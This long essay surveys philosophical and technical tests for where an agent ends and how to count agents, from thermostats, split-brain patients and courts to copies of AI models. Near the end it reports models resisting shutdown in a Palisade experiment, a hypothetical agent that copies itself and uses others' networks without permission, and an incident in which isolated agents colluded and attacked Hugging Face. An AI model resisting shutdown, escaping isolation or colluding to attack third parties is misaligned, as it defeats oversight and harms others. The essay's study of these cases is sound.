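We can find where an agent ends by comparing the predictions we get from grouping its possible parts in different ways. If two people are carrying a sofa through a doorway, we can predict the sofa's path by treating them as one agent that wants it in the next room. If one of them stops to answer the phone, we have to treat them as two agents to explain what happens.

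One way to tell how useful a goal is is to measure how much it shortens a description of behavior. Suppose a mouse makes 20 left-or-right turns in a maze. Listing them takes 20 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If we have a map and the mouse takes the shortest route to cheese in one of eight rooms, we only have to name the room. That takes 3 bits, so the goal saves 17.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, criticise a definition of this kind by Orseau and colleagues for two reasons. First, if a mouse makes only one turn, its whole behaviour is already a single bit, so the description can't be shortened. Second, the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe behaves just as a device for stopping water would, so the method may count it as an agent.

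The main objection to the intentional stance is that we can credit anything with a goal. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees, which perfectly fits the goal of doing so. A rock might have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour face a mathematical version of this problem, since any behaviour is consistent with a goal that values every outcome equally. An agent with that goal has no reason to prefer one action to another.

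A more formal version of the test has a similar difficulty. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) examines whether we can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as the beliefs of something solving a decision problem. We can interpret even a machine with no outputs as influencing the world, although it can't influence its actual surroundings.

Dennett answers that attributing a goal to something has to help us predict what it does. Saying that a rock "wants to roll downhill" adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity. But whether a goal helps depends on who is predicting. Someone who could calculate every current in a chess computer could predict its moves without knowing that it is trying to give checkmate.

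### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on the observer's convenience in this way. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change how it behaves if its actions affected the world differently. The experimenter changes one feature of the world at a time, lets the system learn about the change, and records whether its rule for choosing actions changes too.

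Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, and if it goes left, 30%. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. If the cheese is still usually on the right but the mouse slips three times in four, the mouse should also try to go left, since it will probably slide to the right. The rock in the pipe fails the test because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

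The test can also separate ultimate goals from instrumental ones. Suppose the experimenter makes the cheese equally easy to get wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues count agents by working out which decisions respond to which ultimate goals, then grouping connected decisions and goals together. One of their examples is actor-critic, a common design in machine learning. The critic estimates the reward that each action will bring, and the actor uses those estimates to choose an action. If the experimenter changes how actions affect the world, the critic adjusts its estimates, but the actor responds only once those estimates have changed. The test therefore finds two agents, a critic that aims at accurate estimates and an actor that aims at a high score from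 the critic. When the description leaves out some of the variables, the test finds one agent that tries to get the reward.

Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions. They reject a third, in which only the critic is an agent, because it wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

The number of agents depends on which variables the experimenter includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Their proof that the method finds the right agents assumes that every agent responds to each change in the best possible way. A person who hears about a change but keeps acting out of habit could fail the test on that occasion.

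### Separating the inside from the outside

A *Markov blanket* is a set of facts that makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside once we know those facts. For example, suppose a night watchman works in a windowless room, and it rains on half of all nights. A colleague outside phones him to report the weather and is right nine times in ten. The watchman wears his raincoat on his rounds 80% of the time after a report of rain and 20% after a dry report.

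The watchman therefore wears the coat on 74% of rainy nights and 26% of dry ones, so we learn something about the weather by seeing it. But if we already know what the colleague reported, we learn nothing more from the coat. After a report of rain, for example, the watchman wears it 80% of the time whether or not it is really raining. This makes the phone call a blanket between his choice and the weather.

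*An Investigation of the Free Energy Principle for Emotion Recognition* explains that, in a diagram of causes, the blanket around something consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. To see why those other causes are needed, suppose that either a burglar or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Burglars and earthquakes are normally unrelated, but if we know the alarm has rung, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. The alarm alone therefore doesn't separate the burglar from the rest of the world.

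The *free energy principle*, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that living systems survive by minimising a quantity that roughly measures how surprising their sensations are. Its supporters use Markov blankets to mark the boundaries of living things. They divide a blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) argue that every living system has a blanket, and that many systems with blankets can form a larger system with a blanket of its own. According to *A Bayesian framework for happiness, health, and psychological well-being*, the boundary need not coincide with a membrane.

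*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) objects that this confuses a tool for reasoning with a physical boundary. It calls the tool a "Pearl blanket", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the supposed boundary a "Friston blanket". Whether the phone call separates the watchman from the weather depends on what we include in the diagram. If he can also feel a damp draught under the door, the call alone no longer separates him from the weather. Moving from the diagram to a claim about where an agent physically ends takes further philosophical premises, which the paper argues the success of the mathematics can't supply.

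Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that there is a continuum between Markov blankets as tools and Markov blankets as real boundaries. *There is no “inference within a model”* argues that neither kind of blanket can settle the dispute over whether the contents of a person's mind depend on things outside it.

Blankets are also too common to identify agents, as their supporters' work shows most clearly. *On Bayesian mechanics* argues that essentially all physical systems have blankets, and reports that for a very broad class of systems, the chance of finding one approaches certainty as the system gets larger. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* describes an organism as an almost endless series of blankets within blankets. If a stone and every organ in the boxer's body have blankets, finding a blanket isn't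 enough to identify a contestant.

### Carrying information into the future

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) wanted a way to recognise individuals without knowing in advance what they look like. They imagine visitors to another planet who have measurements of everything there but don't know what kind of life to expect. They propose that an individual is a collection of things that carries information about itself from the past into the future, whether or not it has a cell wall or offspring.

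The measure is *mutual information*. If *S* is the state of a system now and *S′* is its state later, then

I(*S*; *S′*) = H(*S*) + H(*S′*) − H(*S*, *S′*)

H is the uncertainty about a state, in bits. The result is the number of bits by which knowing the present reduces our uncertainty about the future.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), describes the procedure as taking many measurements over time, grouping them in different ways, and keeping the groups whose members continue to behave in a coordinated way. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* turns this into a rule for finding an individual's boundary. The group must predict its own future better than any of its parts does, and adding anything to it must make the prediction worse.

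Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a coin on Monday to choose a red or green hat, and then swap hats every night. Ann's hat color on Monday doesn't help predict her color on Tuesday, when she wears Ben's Monday hat, so she alone carries no information about her hat color from one day to the next. Neither does Ben. But the two Monday colors together determine both Tuesday colors, so the pair carries 2 bits forward.

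If we add Carl, who tosses a coin for his hat every morning, the three have 3 bits of uncertainty each day and carry only 2 forward, so the rule identifies Ann and Ben together as the individual. But if we look only every second day, Ann and Ben each have their own hat back and each carries 1 bit forward without the other, so the number of individuals depends on how often we look.

Krakauer and colleagues treat individuality as a matter of degree and allow one individual to contain others, as a colony contains ants. They also describe three forms of individuality, organismal, colonial and driven, which differ in how much they depend on their environment and how much information they inherit.

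The main difficulty here is that a thing can persist without pursuing a goal. A boulder warms by day and cools at night, and its current temperature predicts its temperature an hour later fairly well, so it carries information about itself forward without having a goal. A boulder that never changed would score zero, because there would be no uncertainty about it to reduce.

Exact copies cause another problem. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) points out that they have the same content, so no measure of that content can tell them apart. It proposes adding experiments that alter the things being measured. If we scratch one of two identical coins and the other stays smooth, we have reason to count two. This problem doesn't affect a measure that considers one candidate at a time, but counting contestants requires comparing candidates.

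### Controlling what crosses the boundary

In a series of posts on boundaries, the AI researcher Andrew Critch also starts from Markov blankets but focuses on the information that gets past them. He divides the world into a system's inside, its surroundings and a boundary between them. The boundary has a passive part, through which the surroundings affect the system, and an active part, through which the system affects its surroundings. *Infiltration* is information that gets in without going through the passive part, and *exfiltration* is information that gets out without going through the active part. The boundary holds better when there is less of either.

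For example, suppose the firm is bidding for a patent and has secretly set a limit on what it will pay. If there are 1,024 equally likely limits, the secret contains 10 bits of information. The firm's bids are the active part of its boundary. If a careless employee reveals which quarter of the range the limit is in, 2 bits leak out without passing through that boundary. If a rival bribes the treasurer to lower the limit, outside influence has also bypassed the boundary.

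Critch wants to treat boundaries as more basic than preferences. If that works, we can recognise the bribe as a violation without knowing why the firm wants the patent. Related work uses the term "membranes" instead of boundaries, because a membrane maintains itself and is selective. A bacterium's membrane lets in nutrients and keeps out many toxins. A country that inspects goods at its border is also selective, as is a computer system that gives each program access only to the files it needs.

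But something can have a strong boundary without being an agent, as a locked safe does, and a chess program can win even when its code is published. The measures also rest on an assumption about which channels are legitimate. In the earlier example, a rival might defeat an AI that does whatever Paul wants by persuading Paul to want something else. The rival's words would enter through Paul's ears, which are part of his passive boundary, so even manipulative persuasion would not count as infiltration.

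### A thermostat, a house and its owner

We can see how the five tests differ by applying them to a house with a thermostat. The thermostat turns the heater on when the room is below 20 degrees and off when it is above. The owner sets the dial, opens windows and calls a technician if something breaks.

Under the intentional stance, we can say that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes what its sensor indicates. This correctly predicts that it will turn the heater off in a cold room if someone holds a candle under the sensor. But the rule "on below 20, off above" is just as short and gives the same predictions. The thermostat is therefore at best a borderline agent, though a guest who doesn't know how it works may find it useful to think of it as having a goal. We can also treat the owner and thermostat as one agent that wants a warm house, which may predict the heating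 bill quite well.

For the causal test, Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing the heater with something that cools the room. The thermostat would keep turning it on when the room was cold, making the room even colder, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They suggest that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from such a process. The owner of the house can also adapt to the change, by noticing the cold and having someone rewire the thermostat, so the owner and the thermostat together pass the test.

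The thermostat also has a Markov blanket, made up of its sensor, dial and switch. Once we know their states, we can learn nothing more about the room from its internal wiring. But we could draw another blanket around the heater, and another around the whole house.

The information test gives a less obvious answer, that the individual is the whole heating loop of room, heater and thermostat. Suppose we check every ten minutes whether the room is warm or cold and whether the switch is on or off, and each state depends on what the other was ten minutes earlier. This is the same structure as in the hats example. If all four combinations are equally likely, the current state of the room or the switch alone doesn't help predict its own next state, but the two together predict both.

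Under Critch's approach, the thermostat has little control over its boundary, since anyone in the room can turn its dial. The homeowner decides who comes through the front door, so the more important boundary runs around the house, with the thermostat inside it. A stranger who changes the temperature by hacking the thermostat's app has crossed the owner's boundary.

| Test | Thermostat | Heating loop | Owner | Owner and thermostat together |
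|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Borderline | Borderline | Yes | Yes, for some predictions |
| Causal test | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Markov blanket | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information carried forward | No, over ten minutes | Yes | Yes | Only if each helps to predict the other |
| Control of a boundary | Very little | Very little | Yes | Yes, at the walls of the house |

Only the owner clearly passes every test. The tests give different results for the rest partly because they measure different things. Those based on Markov blankets, information and boundaries are about what holds together or stays separate, while the intentional stance and the causal test are about goals. We could first find candidates that hold together and then check which of them pursue goals, which would exclude the boulder and the safe.

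Whether the thermostat is an agent still depends on who is predicting it and on whether we include the people who made it.

### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel and colleagues start from a definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, under which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that we can't test for any of these four conditions without first making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They call a set of these choices a *reference frame*.

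The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. We might count the stick as part of the person if they are feeling their way with it, but not if they are examining it. Similarly, we can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only around the last few layers, and this choice can change which behaviour counts as best for the agent.

Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include, as in the actor-critic case. Whether it has a goal depends on how we tell meaningful goals from trivial ones like the rock's, and whether it adapts depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but the rule that connects them stays the same. The causal test checks for a change in the rule, which explains much of the disagreement in our example.

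Other papers reach similar conclusions from different starting points. *Agency in Physics* (2020) argues that calling something an agent means describing events while ignoring some of their physical causes. For example, a physicist may write that an agent compresses a gas by pushing a piston, but wind could push it too. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent as a stable object, within a chosen layer of description, whose possible actions make a difference to what happens outside it.

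*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if Abel and colleagues are right, agency depends on our perspective and is not an objective feature of a system. That consequence is unwelcome, but it doesn't show that their argument is wrong. The paper proposes three ordered classes of information processing and holds that genuine agency requires the highest.

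Stapleton and Froese (2015) give a stronger realist reply in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* They begin with the same definition by Barandiaran and colleagues but emphasise that some systems produce their own boundaries. We can study part of a bacterium, or the whole dish it swims in, but only the bacterium produces the membrane that keeps its chemistry going, and that chemistry in turn produces the membrane. Its goals also come from its own needs. It swims towards sugar because it will fall apart without food, regardless of what an observer thinks.

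By this standard, the owner is an agent and the thermostat isn't. Someone else made the thermostat's casing and chose its target temperature, and it will last just as long if the room is cold. Stapleton and Froese also doubt that a flock of birds is an agent. A flock exists exactly as long as its birds follow a few simple rules, so it has no way of adapting to save itself. They find an ant colony a more plausible agent, because the ants' behaviour changes with the colony's food supply and temperature in ways that keep it alive.

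I think this reply works for bacteria but doesn't identify all the contestants. A chess program doesn't produce its own boundary, yet it can beat a grandmaster, and a firm can win a patent whether or not it meets the biological standard. The reply also allows several correct answers at once, because both the boxer and trillions of his cells maintain themselves.

The argument of Abel and colleagues that the choice of frame is arbitrary also has a gap, because having to choose a frame doesn't make every choice equally good. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h through a train travelling at 100 km/h, she moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and we can calculate one from the other using the train's speed. There is no comparable rule yet for converting a count of agents in one frame into a count in another, since Abel and colleagues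 describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a precise definition of frames for later. They also leave open how to choose a frame, but mention predictive power as one possibility.

Choosing frames by predictive power would return us to Dennett's approach, but we can improve on it by fixing the question first. The best frame may then not be a matter of taste. To predict the temperature over the next hour, we need to consider the heating loop and can mostly ignore the owner, but we need to include the owner if we want to predict the temperature after someone replaces the heater with a cooler. Borderline cases may stay borderline, but no sensible frame makes the owner a non-agent or the rock an agent.

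### Describing a whole and its parts as agents

We still want to describe the boxer's body and some of its parts, or a company and its departments, as agents at the same time. Standard decision theory makes this difficult because it starts with a fixed agent that has its own possible actions, beliefs and goals. Game theory also starts with a fixed list of players.

Suppose the firm has two departments, and each can either share its engineers or keep them. We can treat the departments as two players, each choosing what is best for itself given what the other does, or treat the firm as one player that chooses for both. But we can't simply put all three into the same game, because once both departments have chosen, the firm has nothing left to choose. The diagrams of Kenton and colleagues have a similar restriction. Each decision belongs to only one agent, so they needed separate diagrams to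 show actor-critic as two agents and as one.

Another problem is that the standard theory takes goals as given. A firm can change its departments' goals by changing what it rewards, and the departments may influence the firm's goals.

Some mathematics can describe parts and wholes together if we leave goals out. In *Behavioral Mereology*, Smithe and Gavranović (2019) explain an approach by Fong, Myers and Spivak in which each part limits what the others can do. If a rabbit's legs are running hard, its heart must be beating fast, but a fast heartbeat is also compatible with sitting still in fear. The approach works for parts within parts, but we can't use it to determine which of them want anything.

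Work on *hierarchical agency* tries to reintroduce goals. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) combines sub-agents into a larger agent by multiplying the probabilities they give to each outcome. It first raises each probability to a power that reflects the sub-agent's weight, then scales the products to add up to one.

Suppose the owner turns the heating on half the time. We could describe him as a comfort-loving part that favours heating with probability 0.8 and a thrifty part that favours it with probability 0.2. With equal weights, heating gets √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.4, and no heating also gets 0.4, so each has a probability of one half. But parts with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 also give one half, and so does adding a third part with a probability of 0.5.

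The paper proves in general that we can split an agent into any number of different sub-agents, so we can't tell from the owner's behaviour alone how many parts he has. We would need something like the causal test. If a rise in the price of gas changed only the thrifty part's preferences, and a draught changed only the other part's, we would have better grounds for treating them as separate.

The same paper also considers agents that join groups. An agent's overall goals may fit the group's even though one of its sub-agents conflicts with them. In the paper's example, the group wants to be productive, but one of the agent's sub-agents is a desire to sleep.

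In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, agents belong to a layer of description, so a firm could be an agent in one layer and its employees could be agents in another. This avoids counting the same decision twice, but the definition doesn't by itself explain how a firm changes what its employees want.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) approaches the problem through delegation, where one agent hands a goal to another. It leaves open what else must carry over, such as the budget, the constraints, responsibility for the result and the power to take the task back. Delegating to an ordinary thermostat causes little trouble, because the owner can turn the dial back and the thermostat has no other goals. A manager hired to run the house may keep it at exactly 20 degrees but also have other goals, such as getting a larger budget next year.

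## Divided minds, committees and copies of one AI model

When the parts of a system can reason, each may have its own beliefs and goals, which strengthens the case for counting each part as a separate agent. A house manager, unlike a thermostat, can disagree with the owner about what to do. The human brain may have reasoning parts like this, and surgeons have sometimes cut the main connection between its two halves.

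### Patients with a divided brain

The brain's left and right hemispheres exchange information mainly through a band of nerve fibres called the corpus callosum. Surgeons have cut it in a small number of people to relieve epilepsy that other treatments couldn't control. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite half of the visual field, so an experimenter can show a picture to only one of a patient's hemispheres by flashing it to one side of the point the patient is looking at. Each hemisphere also mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere produces speech.

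Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others began testing such patients in the 1960s. The patients could name a picture shown on the right. If it was shown on the left, they said they had seen nothing, but their left hand could pick out the matching object. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, and couldn't explain why. In another test, researchers flashed a digit on Joe's left and asked him to guess it aloud. His left hand pointed up or down to signal higher or lower, and he reached the right answer. This looks like a game between two players, though he may have known the digit all along and only had trouble saying it.

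In *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1971) argues that split-brain patients have no whole number of minds. He describes a patient who sees the word "pencil" on one side and "toothbrush" on the other, then feels for the object behind a screen with both hands. The hands search separately, and each discards the object the other is looking for.

Nagel considered five descriptions of split-brain patients and rejected all of them. The right hemisphere might be an automaton, or it might have conscious experiences that don't amount to a mind. He thought its ability to follow instructions and recognise objects ruled out both. The patients might have two minds, but outside the laboratory they behave much like anyone else, which would be surprising if two minds shared the body. They might have one mind, but it would be reading two words at once without being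 able to compare them. Or the second mind might exist only during the experiments, but flashing a word on a screen doesn't seem enough to create one.

According to *Split Brains*, the philosopher Derek Parfit also concluded that these patients have no countable number of minds. In *Counting Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) defend the more general claim that a case can fall somewhere between one conscious subject and two. We accept something similar for clouds, which can be partly joined.

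To count the agents in a split-brain patient, we only have to ask which goals and beliefs best explain what the patient does. We need two sets to explain what the patient's hands do behind a screen in an experiment, but only one to explain how the same patient cooks dinner that evening.

Newer experiments have made the division look less complete. In *Split brain*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) studied two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. As expected, the patients couldn't compare pictures on opposite sides of the visual field. But wherever something appeared in the visual field, they could report its presence and location, aloud or with either hand. One patient was better at matching pictures to other pictures on the left and to words on the right, regardless of which hand he used or whether he spoke. Pinto and colleagues concluded that perception was divided but that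 each patient was still one conscious agent.

Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that two separate hemispheres could produce the same results by giving each other cues. If the right hemisphere sees a flash and moves the eyes slightly towards it, the left hemisphere can detect the movement and say where the flash was. The patients had years after their operations to learn to do this. Information may also pass through deeper connections that the surgeons left intact, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. De Haan and colleagues, who include researchers from both sides of the dispute, agree that the evidence can't yet show whether there is one conscious agent or two.

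Later studies haven't settled the matter. *Visual integration across fixation* reports two experiments with one patient, who could combine information from the two sides deliberately but didn't do so automatically, and was unaware of the failure. The researchers interpret this as a unified conscious mind with divided unconscious processing. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* found the usual signs of division in every patient whose corpus callosum had been completely cut, but none in a patient whose surgeons had spared only the rear part. If this holds for other people, a fairly small connection is enough to keep the hemispheres working together.

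In counting agents, conflict between the hemispheres matters more than how much information they share. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes patients who reach with one hand for the clothes they want to wear while the other hand takes something else. They regard the hand as a misbehaving limb and don't report a second personality. Their reports are weak evidence against a second agent because they come from the hemisphere that can talk.

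I think each of these patients counts as one agent in most of what they do, and as two during short periods when their hands pursue different goals.

### Bargaining with a future self

A person with an intact brain can also have conflicting goals. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, whose *Breakdown of Will* came out in 2001, explains self-control as bargaining between a person's present and future selves. He starts from experiments suggesting that the value people and animals give a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. A common formula for this is

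present value = amount / (1 + *k* × delay)

where a larger *k* means more impatience.

Suppose a woman can either watch films late into the night, which is worth 60 to her, or go to bed and be rested the next day, which is worth 100. Let *k* be 1 and measure the delay in days. A day before, the films are worth 60/2, or 30, and the rest is worth 100/3, or about 33, so she plans to go to bed. At bedtime the films are worth 60 and the rest is worth 100/2, or 50, so she stays up. Her preference has reversed, although only the time has changed.

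Impatience alone doesn't cause this. If every day of delay halved the value of a reward, she would prefer the films by 60 to 50 at bedtime and by 30 to 25 the day before, so she would plan to stay up and then do so.

According to Ainslie, she can resist the films by treating tonight as a precedent. If she expects to do on later nights whatever she does tonight, she has to compare two series of nights. Over four nights, staying up is worth 60 + 30 + 20 + 15, or 125, and going to bed is worth 50 + 33 + 25 + 20, or 128, so she prefers to go to bed. Over three nights, staying up would still win by 110 to 108, so the precedent works only if she believes that enough later nights depend on tonight's choice.

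Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but all do better if nobody cheats. Tonight's self would like to be the only one to stay up, but it goes to bed because later selves would have less reason to keep the rule if it didn't. This also explains why people look for exceptions such as birthdays, which let them break a rule without setting a precedent.

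Unlike most bargainers, tomorrow's self can't punish tonight's, and it inherits her memories and most of her goals. Tonight's choice may also only indicate what she will do later without causing it, in which case going to bed tonight doesn't bring her rest on later nights. For Ainslie's account to work, tonight's choice must affect later ones partly through her expectations. If she stays up tonight, she will trust herself less tomorrow, and a rule she doesn't expect to keep gives her little reason to go to bed.

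It is simpler to describe her as one agent with inconsistent preferences than as a new agent every night. But the bargaining description, unlike the simpler one, predicts that she will find it easier to go to bed if she thinks of the choice as one of many. That gives us some reason to treat her present and future selves as sub-agents, even though they share a body and are never awake at the same time.

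### Three judges and a contract

The members of a committee are plainly separate agents. Here the harder question is whether the committee is another one.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use the example of a court with three judges, a problem that legal scholars had already noticed. Suppose a builder owes damages only if he had a valid contract and broke it. The judges disagree:

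| | Was the contract valid? | Did he break it? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers contradict each other, even though each judge's own answers are consistent. Most of the judges think the contract was valid, most think the defendant broke it, and most think he owes nothing.

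In 2002 List and Pettit proved that this problem isn't limited to courts or simple majorities. Suppose a group votes on connected questions like these using a method that accepts any consistent opinions its members may hold, gives every member the same influence, and settles each question by the same rule, based only on the votes on that question. No such method can guarantee that the group's answers will be complete and consistent.

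The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and working out the third from the results. It then finds that the builder owes damages, although two of the three judges think he doesn't. If it follows precedent, it will have to rule the same way in the next similar case.

List and Pettit infer that a group can have views of its own. An agent can't act sensibly on contradictory views, and a group can be sure of avoiding them only if it is willing to depart from the majority view on some questions. A lawyer predicting the court's next ruling therefore has to know its procedure and past decisions, because knowing only that most of the judges would let the builder off could lead to the wrong prediction. This is the argument behind List's view that courts, firms and states can be agents.

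The obvious reply is that only the court's members act. The judges read the evidence and vote, and a clerk types the ruling. Anyone who knows how each judge will vote and which procedure they have agreed on can work out the ruling without assuming that the court believes anything.

List and Pettit accept that a group acts only through its members. They claim only that describing the group as an agent can explain things that are hard to see by looking at the members one at a time. Acting only through members also doesn't rule out group agents in general, because a boxer acts only through his cells and we still count him as an agent.

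But judges, unlike cells, can foresee the result and vote to change it. The second judge thinks the builder owes nothing. If he pretends to think the contract was invalid, the majority on that question changes to "no" and the builder goes free. We then have to know the second judge's goal to predict the court's ruling. So a group is a better candidate for an agent when its members follow its procedure even if they dislike the outcome.

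To be an agent, a group needs goals that it acts on as well as consistent views. A spreadsheet could combine the three judges' votes without contradicting itself, but it wouldn't be an agent. A firm that spends ten years developing a drug, replacing most of its staff along the way, has such goals more clearly than a court that waits for others to bring it cases.

### What to count in an AI system

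Unlike a judge, who has only one body, a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can run in many places at once. It consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, which its developers produce through training. An AI agent in the everyday sense is a language model working on a task with some independence, usually with tools such as a web browser.

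Suppose a company runs one trained model on three servers, and in the course of an hour it takes part in 12 conversations. In two of them, it begins as a helpful assistant and later takes on another character, the same one both times. Four of the other conversations belong to a team of copies doing one job together. We can count the possible agents in at least six ways:

| What we count | Number |
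|---|---|
| Trained models | 1 |
| Running copies, one on each server | 3 |
| Conversations | 12 |
| Roles, counted separately in each conversation | 14 |
| Roles, counting the same character only once | 2 |
| The team as one, and every other conversation separately | 9 |

Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers to count agents by conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarise his reasons. The weights don't change during a conversation, and a model may behave so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires describes it. Counting running copies doesn't work either, because one conversation may use a server in New York for the first reply and one in Texas for the next, and each server handles many unrelated conversations at the same time.

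Chalmers counts one participant in a conversation that changes from one trained model to another halfway through, while Beckmann and Butlin count two. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results that it uses for each later word. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to continue a poem after a line ending in "grab it". The word "rabbit" was already active inside the model before it began the next line, which it then ended with that word. If another model took over after the first two words of that line, it would receive the text but not the plan, and it might choose a different rhyme. When the conversation only moves to another server, the same model rebuilds nearly the same intermediate results and can continue with its plan.

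The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the impression of talking to one lasting partner is an illusion, because only the transcript and the similar weights connect one step of a conversation with the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the stored results provide many more connections. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, a prediction that follows a hundred earlier pieces of text draws on 64,000 links to them. As with the boulder's temperature, carrying information forward doesn't show that anything has a goal, and the planned rhyme is better evidence of one.

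They also take roles seriously, because a role can have more consistent goals than the conversation it appears in. In one experiment, they used a conversation that had gradually led a model to describe itself as conscious. They edited the stored traces of that character without changing any words in the conversation. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a language model. So the character had a cause inside the model that they could find and alter. They tested only one model and call the result preliminary.

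If a role has its own goals, a conversation in which the AI changes roles may contain two agents, one after the other. The main objection is that the second role can still draw on everything the first one stored. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain. He kept his memories, and few people think the accident replaced him with someone else. Beckmann and Butlin leave open three possibilities, which correspond to 12, 14 and 2 in the table.

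An agent may also last longer than a single conversation. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests agents that keep their identity and memory in files on a computer. In each test, the agent loads these files at the start of each of 32 new conversations. The paper attributes the agent's persistence to the files, not to the model's weights. By that standard, all 32 conversations in a test involve the same agent.

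### Copies with the same goal

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose counting AIs by their goals so that the law can decide whom to hold responsible when an AI system does harm. In their example, an AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself to improve someone's internet connection, and the group ends up using other people's networks without permission. A penalty will deter the guilty agent only if it affects something that agent cares about.

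They explain this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin cares as much about the other getting what she wants as about getting it herself. Anna will then gladly confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her money before a court can take it. To deter them, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

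Copies of one model could be like either pair of twins. If each copy wants its user to get help, no matter who provides it, copies working for the same user have a single goal. If each wants to be the one that helps, they are rivals, even though their weights are identical.

Arbel and colleagues cite a Palisade Research experiment in which models that sometimes resisted shutdown did so more often after reading that no other copy of them existed. This suggests that some models treat the survival of a copy as a partial substitute for their own.

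Training can change a model's attitude to being replaced. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to think of themselves in different ways. Five models trained to see themselves as their weights, tools and memory together approved of being replaced by an identical system in 75 to 100% of their answers. Four of the five approved of being replaced by an unrelated system in at most 9%. The number of agents may therefore depend partly on what developers teach their models to count as themselves, if the models act in line with their answers.

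But a shared goal doesn't seem enough to make two things one agent. Two charities on different continents may both want to end malaria without knowing of each other. They won't divide the work, and we would predict their behaviour badly if we treated them as one agent. Arbel and colleagues partly allow for this by borrowing John Locke's idea that beliefs and desires belong to the same thinker if they interact in the right way. Copies of a model that want the same thing but can't communicate are like the two charities.

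Arbel and colleagues want the law to avoid counting AI agents in advance, so they propose a new kind of company that people would own and AI systems would run. The systems in charge would have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, because anyone with control could spend the company's money. Companies that chose badly would tend to fail, so the survivors would come to behave like single agents. Nobody has tried this yet, and the process would be slow compared with the lifespans of copies, which may be only a few hours.

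### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, copies of AI models that were supposed to be isolated began to communicate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, to test their cybersecurity skills. About 1,200 of them found a way to post on a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, which carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

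Was this one agent, 700 or 1,200?

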